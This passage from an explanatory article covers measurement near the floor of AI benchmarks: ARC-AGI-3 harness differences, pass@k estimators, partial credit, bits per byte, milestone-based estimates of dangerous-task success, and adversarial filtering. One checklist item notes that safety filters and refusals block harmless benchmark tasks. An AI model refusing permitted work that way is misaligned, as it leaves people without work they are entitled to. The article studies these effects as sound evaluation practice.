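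The increase is too large to attribute to the small number of games. Even if every score had been 0 or 100, the widest possible spread, a gain of 25 points would be about 2.1 standard errors, treating the two runs as independent. But OpenAI ran this test itself, on public games. It also reports only one score for the two changes together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

The score can also triple without the model finishing any more levels, because the formula squares the ratio of actions. Using 41% fewer actions on the same levels would raise 13.3% to 38.3%, as long as no level reached the cap. Sol finished additional levels in at least one game, so the increase probably came from both more levels and fewer actions. The squaring also makes ARC-AGI-3 unusually sensitive to memory. If a model forgets what it has explored and doubles its actions by repeating the work,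 its score on every level it finishes falls by three quarters.

### One model under two harnesses

By September, ARC Prize was reporting semi-private results from two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

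| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More reasoning helped a lot in the standard harness but made no visible difference in the adapter. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". More reasoning probably helped in the standard harness because a model without its earlier reasoning has to repeat that work on each turn, and it can do so more thoroughly at a higher effort setting. The higher settings also cost less because the model needed fewer actions. These figures come from single runs, so the differences within the adapter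 column may be due to chance.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the model's 99.9% score as reaching the benchmark's ceiling. Constantin notes that many reports compare this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. That comparison changes both the model and the harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about 55 points above Sol, and the adapter added another 37 points.

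The models themselves had therefore improved a great deal. Claude Opus 5 had already reached 30.2% in July under the official conditions and solved five games that no model had solved before. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize attributed that lead to stronger logical reasoning. No one knows how the launch models would have scored on the semi-private games with their reasoning preserved, so we can't tell how much of the 0.5% floor in March came from the harness.

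### The standing in December 2026

ARC Prize's *Results* page, whose latest entry is from 20 November, lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. It does not label the harness. It lists GPT-5.6 at its standard score of 7.78%, but GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches the adapter result. Readers comparing the scores would mistake part of the harness's effect for progress by the models.

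ARC Prize published results for its 2026 competition on 4 December, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores by harness. The adapter score below for Claude Fable 5.2 is unlabelled on the Results page, but it must come from a setup other than the standard one because the model's standard score is much lower.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
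| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The three models are 31 points apart in the standard harness but less than 3 points apart in the adapter, where they are at the ceiling and a different model leads. Smaller models are still near the floor on the Results page, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and Inception's Mercury 3 Preview at 0.17%.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* entry notes that ARC Prize publishes results for individual games only in the public set and reports the private sets, including the semi-private one, as totals. Outsiders can therefore run the question-by-question checks described earlier only on the public games, which developers have been able to study.

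### Scores near 100% on the public games

Several teams reached similar scores on the public games before Astra appeared, using older models and more elaborate harnesses. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues introduced Schema, a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and plan its moves inside the program. They report 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

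Their procedure somewhat inflates these figures. In the Claude version, Opus 4.8 played first, Fable 5 replayed every game that had scored below 80, and the team kept the higher score. Keeping the better of two attempts raises the average even if the second player is no stronger. An agent that scores 50 or 100 with equal probability averages 75 on one run, but 87.5 if it can replay each game on which it scored 50. The GPT-5.6 version applied the same rule to two effort settings of one model. But this rule can't account for a rise from 13.3% to 95.35%.

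NVIDIA (2026) reports a score of 100 with Claude Opus 5 inside its agent system AVO, which finished all 183 levels of the public games. AVO adds persistent memory, tools for writing and running code, and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. NVIDIA describes this as a rise from a "30% model baseline". That baseline matches Opus 5's official score of 30.16% on the semi-private games, so the two scores differ in the set of games as well as the harness.

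Both results are self-reported. *Schema* (2026), the paper on the first of these systems, explains that ARC Prize does not release the other two sets for general academic use, so outside teams can test only on the 25 public games.

### Comparable conditions or a model's best performance

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defended its minimal harness in a July reply to OpenAI, saying that official scores use a standardised approach without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. If each developer supplied its own harness, a higher score might reflect better software around the model or more effort spent on this one benchmark.

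The *ARC-AGI-3* report also appeals to the benchmark's purpose, which is to show how a system copes with a problem that nobody prepared it for. The human testers had no briefing either. ARC Prize also expects generally useful ideas to move from outside harnesses into the models and their standard interfaces. The report's example is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in steps. It began as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built reasoning into its o1 model.

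OpenAI replies that a test always measures a model together with its harness. The company trains its models to keep their reasoning between steps and deploys them that way in its products, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests a configuration few customers use. The comparison with people supports this point, because the human testers could remember why they had made their earlier moves.

A common harness may also affect some developers' models more than others. The Decoder reports that the two organisations disagreed over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of OpenAI interface with fewer features than Anthropic's. The standard conditions have also changed over time. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* links to a revised prompt that explicitly invites the model to carry information forward.

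ARC Prize's testing policy now rightly states that the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions". The standard score shows how well a model performs with only its own notes, and is better for tracking models over time if the harness stays the same. The adapter score is better evidence of whether a model can learn these games at all. A developer choosing a model for a product that preserves the model's reasoning would learn little from the 31-point spread in the standard scores, and the adapter scores are too close to the ceiling to decide the choice.

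### Whether a harness supplies part of the solution

A harness can also contain knowledge that the model lacks. ARC Prize released an extreme example, a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes a less extreme case. An agent using GPT-5.6 scored 100 and wrote manuals for the games, and an agent using the smaller model Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 using those manuals. The second score shows that Gemini can follow a manual, which is a different skill from working out an unknown game.

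Preserved reasoning and compaction are at the other end of the range. They contain nothing about the games, and Astra's 99.9% came from semi-private games, so they also work outside the public set. Schema and AVO fall in between. NVIDIA says it used the same agent to optimise graphics-chip software and changed only the task-specific tools and evaluation, which suggests a general design. People supplied Schema's strategy of writing the rules as a program, but the model still has to discover the rules.

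The best test is to run the harness on games its designers have never seen. ARC Prize did this with harnesses researchers had built around three public games. One harness, from Duke University, let the model search its own history with Python code. On a variant of the game tr87, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with and without it. ARC Prize concluded that specially engineered harnesses do not carry over to unseen games.

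Two games are weak evidence for such a general conclusion. But the high score on tr87 shows that the model could read the frames and act on them, so the input format alone did not cause its zero on that game. On bp35, difficulty only partly explains the failure. Few people finished the game, but at least ten of the 14 who tried it completed six or more of its nine levels.

In the annual competition, by contrast, Faisal reports that the research group Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. Entrants build their systems for this benchmark, and ARC Prize scores them on the fully private games, so specialised design can carry over to new games of the same kind. The result doesn't show how well these systems would do on other tasks, which is why ARC Prize separates systems tuned to particular games from systems tuned to the benchmark's general format, and keeps both off its official leaderboard.

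### An ordered check for any floor

A benchmark builder who finds low, bunched scores can look for similar faults in the setup. The order of the checks matters because early faults hide later ones. For example, if the software rejects valid answers, extra memory will not raise the score. It is best to change one setting at a time, rerun the same items and compare scores item by item with McNemar's test.

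1. Answer parsing. Read a sample of the replies that scored zero, and send a known correct answer through the whole system. The launch prompt for ARC-AGI-3 told models that the final action in their reply would be executed. A model that ended with "ACTION2, because ACTION4 failed" could therefore have made the wrong move. ARC Prize also accepts structured replies, but only with exactly one action, and a click needs whole-number coordinates from 0 to 63.

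2. Output limits. Count the replies that stopped at the maximum length. A reasoning model may use its whole allowance before it states an answer, and the scorer then records a wrong answer. Rerun those items with twice the limit. Check the input limit too, since a model that can't accept a long document will fail every question about it.

3. Image resolution. Find out what size of image reaches the model after any automatic resizing. If software shrinks a page from 3,000 pixels wide to 1,000, letters 12 pixels high become 4 pixels high. Ask the model to copy out the labels or values it needs, then repeat the failed items with enlarged sections of the image. If the copied values are correct, the difficulty lies elsewhere.

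4. Tools. Record whether the model can run code, search or use a calculator, and whether its tool calls actually work. ARC Prize switches off code execution and web search by default, partly because a search could leak its semi-private games. That is a legitimate choice for a test of unaided reasoning. Running a sample of items with tools shows how much of the floor depends on it.

5. Memory. Save the exact input that the model receives at a late step of a long task, and check that it still includes the goal, the earlier observations and the reasons for earlier decisions. Do this even when the developer's documentation promises a large memory, because the harness may delete messages before the model's own limit applies.

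6. Time. Count the runs that ended because of a limit on steps, hours or money. ARC Prize closes the record of an ARC-AGI-3 run after 24 hours, and its policy caps a run at $10,000, although all the Astra runs in the table above cost more. Missing answers can change a score completely. When ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of grid puzzles, the model returned answers to 29 of 100 tasks and got 89% of those right. That is 26 correct answers, so its score on all 100 tasks could have been anywhere from 26% to 97%. ARC Prize declined to treat the result as representative, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* marks missing answers as incorrect.

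7. Refusals. Search the replies for refusals and the logs for errors from safety filters, which can block harmless tasks. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), which tests agents on ARC-AGI-3 and a set of mazes, reports cybersecurity-related errors and timeouts separately from the scores. A refusal still counts as a failure for someone who needs the task done, but it is not evidence that the model lacks the skill.

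## Measuring progress on tasks that no model completes

If the items, the scoring rule and the test setup are sound, a score near zero means the tasks are beyond current models. Some models may still be much closer to completing them than others. Researchers measure how close each model is by giving it many attempts, awarding credit for parts of a task, calculating the probability it assigns to the correct answer, or estimating its chance of finishing a task from its chance of passing each stage.

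### Many attempts at each item

The most direct method is to report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 0.1% chance of completing a task per attempt and a model with a 1% chance will both almost certainly fail a single attempt. Over 100 attempts, the weaker model has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, and the stronger one has about a 63% chance.

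| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 25% (guessing among four options) | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In practice nobody knows p, and the analyst has only a count of c successes in n attempts. Putting c/n into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. The usual correction comes from a 2021 paper on code generation, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a proof that it is unbiased:

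estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain only failures. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%, while simple substitution gives 67%. The benchmark's score is the average estimate over its items. For large n the counts become hard to work with, so *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for hardware design, computes the fraction as the product of (1 − k/i) for every i from n − c + 1 to n.

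The estimator needs at least k attempts at each item, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* proves that no unbiased estimator exists with fewer. Measuring pass@100 on 100 items therefore takes at least 10,000 runs. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, reduce this cost by estimating how success rates vary across the items and extrapolating from that distribution. They tested the method on 104 combinations of model and benchmark with 80 recorded attempts per item. Using only five attempts to predict results over 60, they cut the average error from 13.7 to 1.4 points on a set of 3,600 science questions, and from 12.9 to 4.8 points on sets of 30 mathematics problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the 95% intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide. (*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar approach.)

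Extrapolation requires some successes. If every attempt at every item fails, the best-fitting distribution gives every item a success rate of zero, so the method predicts no successes for any number of attempts. The analyst then has only an upper bound on the success rate, which is 3 divided by the number of independent items.

The ranking of two models by pass@k can also depend on k. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example with three problems. One model solves them 0.1%, 70% and 90% of the time, and another solves them 5%, 10% and 25% of the time. On a single attempt, the first model averages 53% and the second 13%. With 20 attempts, the second model leads by 84% to 67%, because the first almost never solves the hardest problem. Pass@20 is the relevant measure for a programmer who can run automatic tests on 20 candidate programs, but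 someone who will use the first answer needs pass@1.

### Lucky guesses and unreliable successes

Pass@k is unreliable at large k when answers can be guessed. On a four-option question, a model that picks at random has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Questions without answer options can also be guessable. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guesser has a 0.1% chance per attempt and would score 9.5% on pass@100. A model that can rule out most of the range without solving the problem would score higher. Reporting a random guesser's score at the same k shows how much of a result luck could explain, and reading the successful attempts shows whether the reasoning supports the answer.

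A high pass@100 is also of little use unless someone can recognise the successful attempt. A test suite can do that for a program, but a company that receives 100 versions of a financial forecast, one of them correct, has no such test.

Reliability calls for the opposite measure, usually written pass^k, which is the probability that all k attempts succeed. Its unbiased estimate for one item is C(c, k) / C(n, k). With 8 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate for five attempts is 22%, while raising 0.8 to the fifth power gives 33%. The share of items solved on every attempt can distinguish models that look identical on a single run:

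| Model | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance on every item | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| Always solves the same half of the items | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On a benchmark of 80 data-analysis tasks, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis gives a model credit for a task only if it succeeds on all five attempts, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. This rule worsens an existing floor effect, since a model with a 20% chance of success per attempt passes all five only 0.03% of the time. The rule is therefore useful once models succeed fairly often, and pass@k is the better choice before then.

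### Credit for parts of a task

Long tasks usually have identifiable parts, and an agent may complete most of them without finishing the task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares an agent that completes 8 of 10 subtasks with one that completes a single subtask. Both fail the task, so they get the same pass-or-fail score. The paper proposes a weighted share of completed subtasks as the main measure when success on all attempts is close to zero.

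Partial credit can overstate progress if it counts parts of a task that are worthless alone. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, records which checks depend on others, and if a check fails, all the checks that depend on it fail too. Suppose a task has five checks, each dependent on the one before, and an agent fails the first by opening the wrong customer's account but then fills in every form correctly. The agent scores zero under this rule but could score 80% without it.

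A second problem is that an agent can earn credit for doing nothing. If a check requires that the agent delete no records, an agent that never starts will pass it. Artificial Analysis avoids this in its version of AutomationBench, a set of office-software tasks, by giving credit only for objectives, which the agent must bring about. Guardrails are conditions that already hold at the start, and breaking one reduces the task's score to zero.

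Weights and graders also affect the result. *Bank-World* (2026) tests agents on banking work. Claude Opus had the highest partial-credit score on its multi-turn tasks when OpenAI's Sol graded the answers, but Gemini led by 0.571 to 0.566 when Opus was the grader. Opus had the highest rate of full passes under both graders, although none of the multi-turn differences was conclusive. Partial credit depends on many small judgments, so a lead of this size is weak evidence of a difference between the models.

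For these reasons, some benchmarks calculate partial credit but do not rank by it. *sudo L7* (2026), a set of 60 software-engineering tasks, assigns each criterion a severity level, and only failures at the two most serious levels can prevent a pass. It also calculates a weighted partial score, but its leaderboard shows the pass rate. Excluding minor criteria from the pass requirement modestly reduces a floor effect and keeps the meaning of a pass clear.

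### AA-Briefcase: many checks passed, few tasks finished

The two kinds of score can be far apart on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of 91 private tasks from four simulated office projects. An agent must use thousands of emails, chat messages and other files to produce items such as board presentations and financial models. Graders apply a list of pass-or-fail checks to each result. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* reported that the leading model, Claude Fable 5, passed every check on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 tasks, no model passed more than half of the checks.

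The leading model fully completed 3% of the 91 tasks, or about three. It would have needed six for a statistically significant lead over a model that completed none. If no other model exceeded 3%, the full-completion rate could not reliably distinguish any two of the models tested at launch.

The share of checks passed varies much more. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *How Thinking Machines Lab’s Inkling performs on agentic knowledge work* (2026), both from July, give these figures:

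| Model | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56% |
| Kimi K3 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.8% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 21.4% |
| Inkling | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 18.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 14.8% |

Scores span 41 points, compared with about 3 points when only full completion counts. Artificial Analysis runs each task once, so models with similar scores may still be indistinguishable. If a model's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the gap between two models is about 3.7 points. The drop from GPT-5.6 Sol to MiMo-V2.5-Pro is then more than five standard errors, while the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 is less than one and a half.

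Repeated attempts would be an expensive alternative here. Claude Fable 5 cost more than $31 per task, so 100 attempts at each of the 91 tasks would cost over $280,000.

The headline score on AA-Briefcase is an Elo rating, which rates a model by its wins and losses against other models. It combines results on the benchmark's checks with direct comparisons of analytical quality and presentation. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol was 113 Elo points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5, although it passed a slightly smaller share of the checks. Such comparisons can rank models even when none finishes a task, but they do not show how close any model is to finishing.

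The 3% figure also dates from launch. In December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, and Claude Fable 5 was no longer among the top 15 entries.

A pass mark slightly below 100% is a possible compromise, but it may not raise scores much. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark for tax work has 50 assignments and passes an attempt that meets 95% of the grading criteria. The top three models score 10.8%, 9.6% and 9.2%, which is a spread of less than one assignment.

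### The probability of the correct answer

A language model produces text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. The logarithm of this product is the log-likelihood.

Longer answers have lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens. Bits per byte corrects for length:

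bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) / number of bytes in the answer

A lower number of bits per byte is better. Suppose the correct answer is 8 bytes long and a model gives it a probability of 1 in 65,536. That is 16 bits, or 2 bits per byte. If a better model gives it a probability of 1 in 4,096, the figure falls to 1.5. The two models would succeed on 0.0015% and 0.024% of attempts, so even 1,000 attempts would probably not distinguish them. Calculating the log-likelihood once for each model is enough to show the difference.

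*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) used 30 benchmarks to study which measures are useful when developers have only small models to test. It defines signal as the gap between the highest and lowest scores among similar-sized models, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over the last few versions saved during training, also divided by the average. Dividing signal by noise largely cancels the two averages, so a very low average does not inflate the ratio as it does the discriminability score.

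They then tested whether a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio predicts how often small models rank two collections of training text in the same order as large models, which matters to developers. Using models trained on 25 collections, they found that benchmarks with a higher ratio gave more agreement, with a correlation of 0.79. Replacing the usual score with bits per byte improved the agreement on 90% of the benchmarks and reduced the error in predicting a large model's result from smaller ones on 73.3% of them.

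| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Agreement between small and large models | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46.0% → 76.7% | 38.6% → 5.9% |
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.9 → 88.6 | 51.0% → 90.0% | 11.9% → 1.9% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68.3% → 95.3% | 23.6% → 1.0% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 23.8 → 29.0 | 59.7% → 61.7% | 7.6% → 27.8% |

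Each cell gives the result for the usual score, then for bits per byte. On GSM8K, a small model's usual score predicted the better collection no more often than chance. Heineman and colleagues found that bits per byte brought the largest improvements on tasks that small models can't do at all. On SQuAD, where the usual score already had a high signal-to-noise ratio, bits per byte barely improved the agreement and greatly increased the prediction error.

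The agreement formula uses the same measure for small and large models, so the 90% for Minerva MATH means that bits per byte in small models predicted bits per byte in large ones. It does not show that the large models solved more problems. The prediction errors are also relative, so the same absolute error counts for more when the score is low. An error of one percentage point is a third of a score of 3%, but a fiftieth of a score of 50%.

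The method is also often unavailable for closed models, and it measures the probability of only one wording. A model that would write "one half" gets little credit if the official answer is "0.5". If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the answer straight after the question may be a poor predictor of what the model would eventually write. The method works poorly for long agent tasks because many sequences of actions can lead to success and the analyst can calculate the probability of only a few.

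### Estimating rare success from milestones

Safety researchers often want an actual probability that an agent will complete a dangerous task, even if that probability is very small. In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues proposed dividing such a task into milestones, starting the agent at each one as if it had completed all the earlier ones, and multiplying the success rates:

chance of completing the task = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

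If a task has two milestones and the agent passes each 5% of the time, it completes the task on average once in 400 attempts. There is a 78% chance that 100 full attempts would all fail. One hundred attempts at each milestone would produce about five successes at each, and the resulting estimate of the completion rate would have roughly a tenth of the variance.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on ten tasks that the models could sometimes complete, so that each estimate could be compared with a measured success rate. The tests used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, with 100 full runs of each task and 100 runs of each milestone. When a full run counted as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in the set order, nine of the ten measured rates fell within the estimate's 97.5% interval. When any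 run with the correct final answer counted, which is usually what matters, only three did, and the estimates were consistently too low.

The product gives an underestimate because it counts only one route to the answer. An agent may complete the milestones in another order, skip one, or use a method that the task's author did not foresee. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks whose steps depend closely on each other, which favours the method. The underestimate is therefore likely to be larger on more open tasks, such as repairing a large program.

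Phuong and colleagues had a second method for milestones that the agent never passes. A human expert looks through several possible next actions, ordered by their probability under the model, and picks the first one that seems helpful. Picking the action in position i multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)), so even picking the top action halves it, however obvious the step. An agent that needs no help over ten easy steps would therefore get an estimate of 0.1%. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, these estimates had little relation to the measured success rates and were always too low.

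An estimate that is too low is a serious fault in a safety test, because it makes a dangerous ability look rarer than it is. It matters less for judging whether a new model is closer to success than an old one, provided both are underestimated to a similar degree.

If the agent fails every attempt at every milestone, the product is zero and an upper limit is more useful. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a task with four milestones where the agent fails all ten tests at each. They calculated how many attempts the agent could make in real use before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. It could make at least 169 if each failure sends it back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

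The difference arises because an agent that keeps its progress after a failure needs four successes in total, while one that loses it needs four in a row. With a 1% chance at each milestone and 50 attempts, the first agent finishes 0.16% of the time, and the second at most 0.00005%. Both limits assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than it was in the test, which the test can't confirm.

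Other methods extrapolate from observed probabilities to rarer events. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) forecasts the risk of unwanted behaviour over a large number of queries from its probabilities on a much smaller set. The forecast requires future queries to resemble the tested ones and the test set to include enough extreme cases. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

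### When progress on parts does not predict completion

Partial scores can rise for a long time without any model finishing a task if the improvement comes from the easier parts. A model that always passes nine of a task's ten checks but never the tenth scores 90% without completing the task. AA-Briefcase shows some of this pattern. Models that pass at least 30% of checks overall pass about 55% of those that need only the instructions, but about 40% of those that require information from five or more files. Weaker models often miss files or submit unusable work, while stronger ones more often overlook requirements, including some hidden across the source files. A model that has learned to submit a readable spreadsheet will gain many points without getting better at finding those requirements.

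The spread of partial scores gives some indication of how close an agent is to its first full passes. *ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through typed commands, reports partial credit alongside strict passes to separate near misses from early failures. An average partial score of 50% could mean that an agent gets halfway through every task, or that it nearly finishes half of them and fails the rest immediately. The second agent is probably closer to completing a task. Listing the checks that fail most often on nearly finished tasks would show what it still gets wrong.

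Multiplying the success rates of separate milestones can also underestimate success on the whole task when the same cause decides several of them. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe an extreme case with two milestones, in which a single hidden factor makes every attempt in a run succeed or fail. If that factor is favourable 10% of the time, each milestone has a 10% success rate in separate tests and the product is 1%, but the agent completes the whole task 10% of the time. The product can also be too high, because an agent that starts each milestone from a correct, human-written state does not have to work with its own earlier mistakes and may succeed more often than it would in a full run.

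Success rates on individual steps predict success on a whole task much better when the steps are all alike. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimated the reliability of single moves in a disk-moving puzzle from a random sample of steps before attempting the full task. The error rate per step stayed nearly constant as the number of disks grew, so the sample was a sound basis for predicting longer runs. Few office or programming tasks consist of one kind of step repeated many times.

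A benchmark builder can test whether partial scores predict completion by using easier tasks of the same kind, which some models complete. If models with higher partial scores also finish more of these tasks, a rising partial score on the harder ones is reasonable evidence of progress towards completion. If not, the score probably gives too much weight to checks on work that doesn't decide whether the task succeeds, and the builder should change the weights before using it to track progress.

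## Setting the difficulty of a new benchmark

A benchmark separates models best when the difficulty of its items is close to the models' ability. Models improve quickly, so a benchmark matched to today's models will soon be too easy, but today's models will score near the floor on one written for future models.

### How much one item reveals

An item reveals more about a model's ability when a small change in ability greatly changes the chance of success, p. That rate of change is the slope of the item response curve, p(1 − p). An item reveals less when luck has a large effect on the mark, and the variance of a single right-or-wrong mark is also p(1 − p). Statisticians define an item's information as the squared slope divided by the variance:

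item information = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

Information therefore peaks at 0.25, when p is one half and the item's difficulty equals the model's ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* gives the general form, a² × p(1 − p), where a is the item's discrimination. An item with twice the usual discrimination therefore provides four times the usual information at its peak.

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total.

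| Chance of success on every item | Information per item | Standard error of ability, 100 items | Items needed to match 100 items at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.21 | 0.22 | 119 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 | 0.25 | 156 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 0.33 | 278 |
| 3% or 97% | 0.03 | 0.59 | 859 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.01 | 1.0 | 2,525 |

The builder has some leeway, because an item keeps at least 64% of its maximum information while the chance of success is between 20% and 80%. If the best current model starts at 20%, ability can rise by 2.8 units before the score passes 80%. If it starts at 50%, ability can rise by only half as much. On the harder test, though, a model two units weaker than the best one starts at about 3%, where its ability is hard to measure.

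Guessing raises the best success rate to aim for. Under the formula with a guessing rate, a four-option item is most informative when the model succeeds about 68% of the time, and its information is still only 0.155. The loss of information is much greater near the floor, where an open-answer item that a model solves 5% of the time has nearly eight times the information of a four-option item of the same difficulty.

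### One difficulty or a range

A builder can give every item the same difficulty or spread the items over a range. The table compares these two designs, using tests of 100 open-answer items each. The second test's items are spread evenly from three units below the first test's difficulty to three units above it.

| Model's distance from the middle difficulty | Standard error, single difficulty | Standard error, spread |
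|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 1 unit | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 2 units | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 3 units | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 4 units | 0.75 | 0.47 |

The single-difficulty test is more precise for models within about 1.7 units of its centre, and the spread test is more precise for all others. For a model exactly at the centre, the spread test would need about 166 items to be as precise as the single-difficulty test is with 100.

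A developer comparing two versions of one model knows roughly how able they are and can choose mostly items near that level. A public benchmark has to measure both small and large models and stay useful for several years, so it needs items with a range of difficulty. That range should have no wide gaps, since Sun and colleagues proved that progress within a gap can go undetected.

### The filter behind Humanity's Last Exam

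Many benchmark builders raise difficulty by adversarial filtering, which means discarding items that chosen models answer correctly. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used this method to build *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in over a hundred subjects.

Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, with a prize pool of $500,000. Before submission, software tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and tested questions without images on two more models. A short-answer question went forward only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if only one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human reviewers, who selected from them in two rounds.

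| Model | Used in the filter | Score at launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort (text questions only) | No | 13.4% |

These scores are very close to the floor. Multiple-choice questions with at least five options make up 24% of the exam, so a random guesser would score up to 4.8%, and four of the eight models scored less than that. Phan and colleagues warn that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress".

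With 2,500 questions, the 1.4-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to luck. The warning still applies because the filter itself affects the scores.

### How filtering distorts later scores

Suppose a pool has 1,000 items. A model always fails half of them and has a 20% chance of solving each of the others, so it averages 10%. The builder runs the model once and discards the 100 or so items it solves. The model's score from that run on the remaining 900 items is zero by construction. But it still has a 20% chance of solving each of about 400 of them, so on a second run it will get about 80 right and score about 9%, although the model has not changed.

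The builder can filter more strictly by running the model several times and discarding every item it solves at least once. The last column below is for a second model, which also has a 20% chance of solving each item in half of the pool, but its half is unrelated to the first model's.

| Filter runs per item | Items left | Filter model's score on a new run | Second model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
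| 0 | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 900 | 8.9% | 10% |
| 5 | 664 | 4.9% | 10% |
| 20 | 506 | 0.2% | 10% |

After five filter runs, the second model appears twice as good as another model of equal ability. If both models could solve the same items, their scores would fall together and the comparison would stay fair. The size of the distortion therefore depends on how similar the other models are to the one used as a filter.

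Phan and colleagues attribute the above-zero scores at launch to this kind of randomness in the models' answers. They kept the questions that models solved on the later run, because removing them would have made the filter much stricter.

### Whether filtering penalises the filter models

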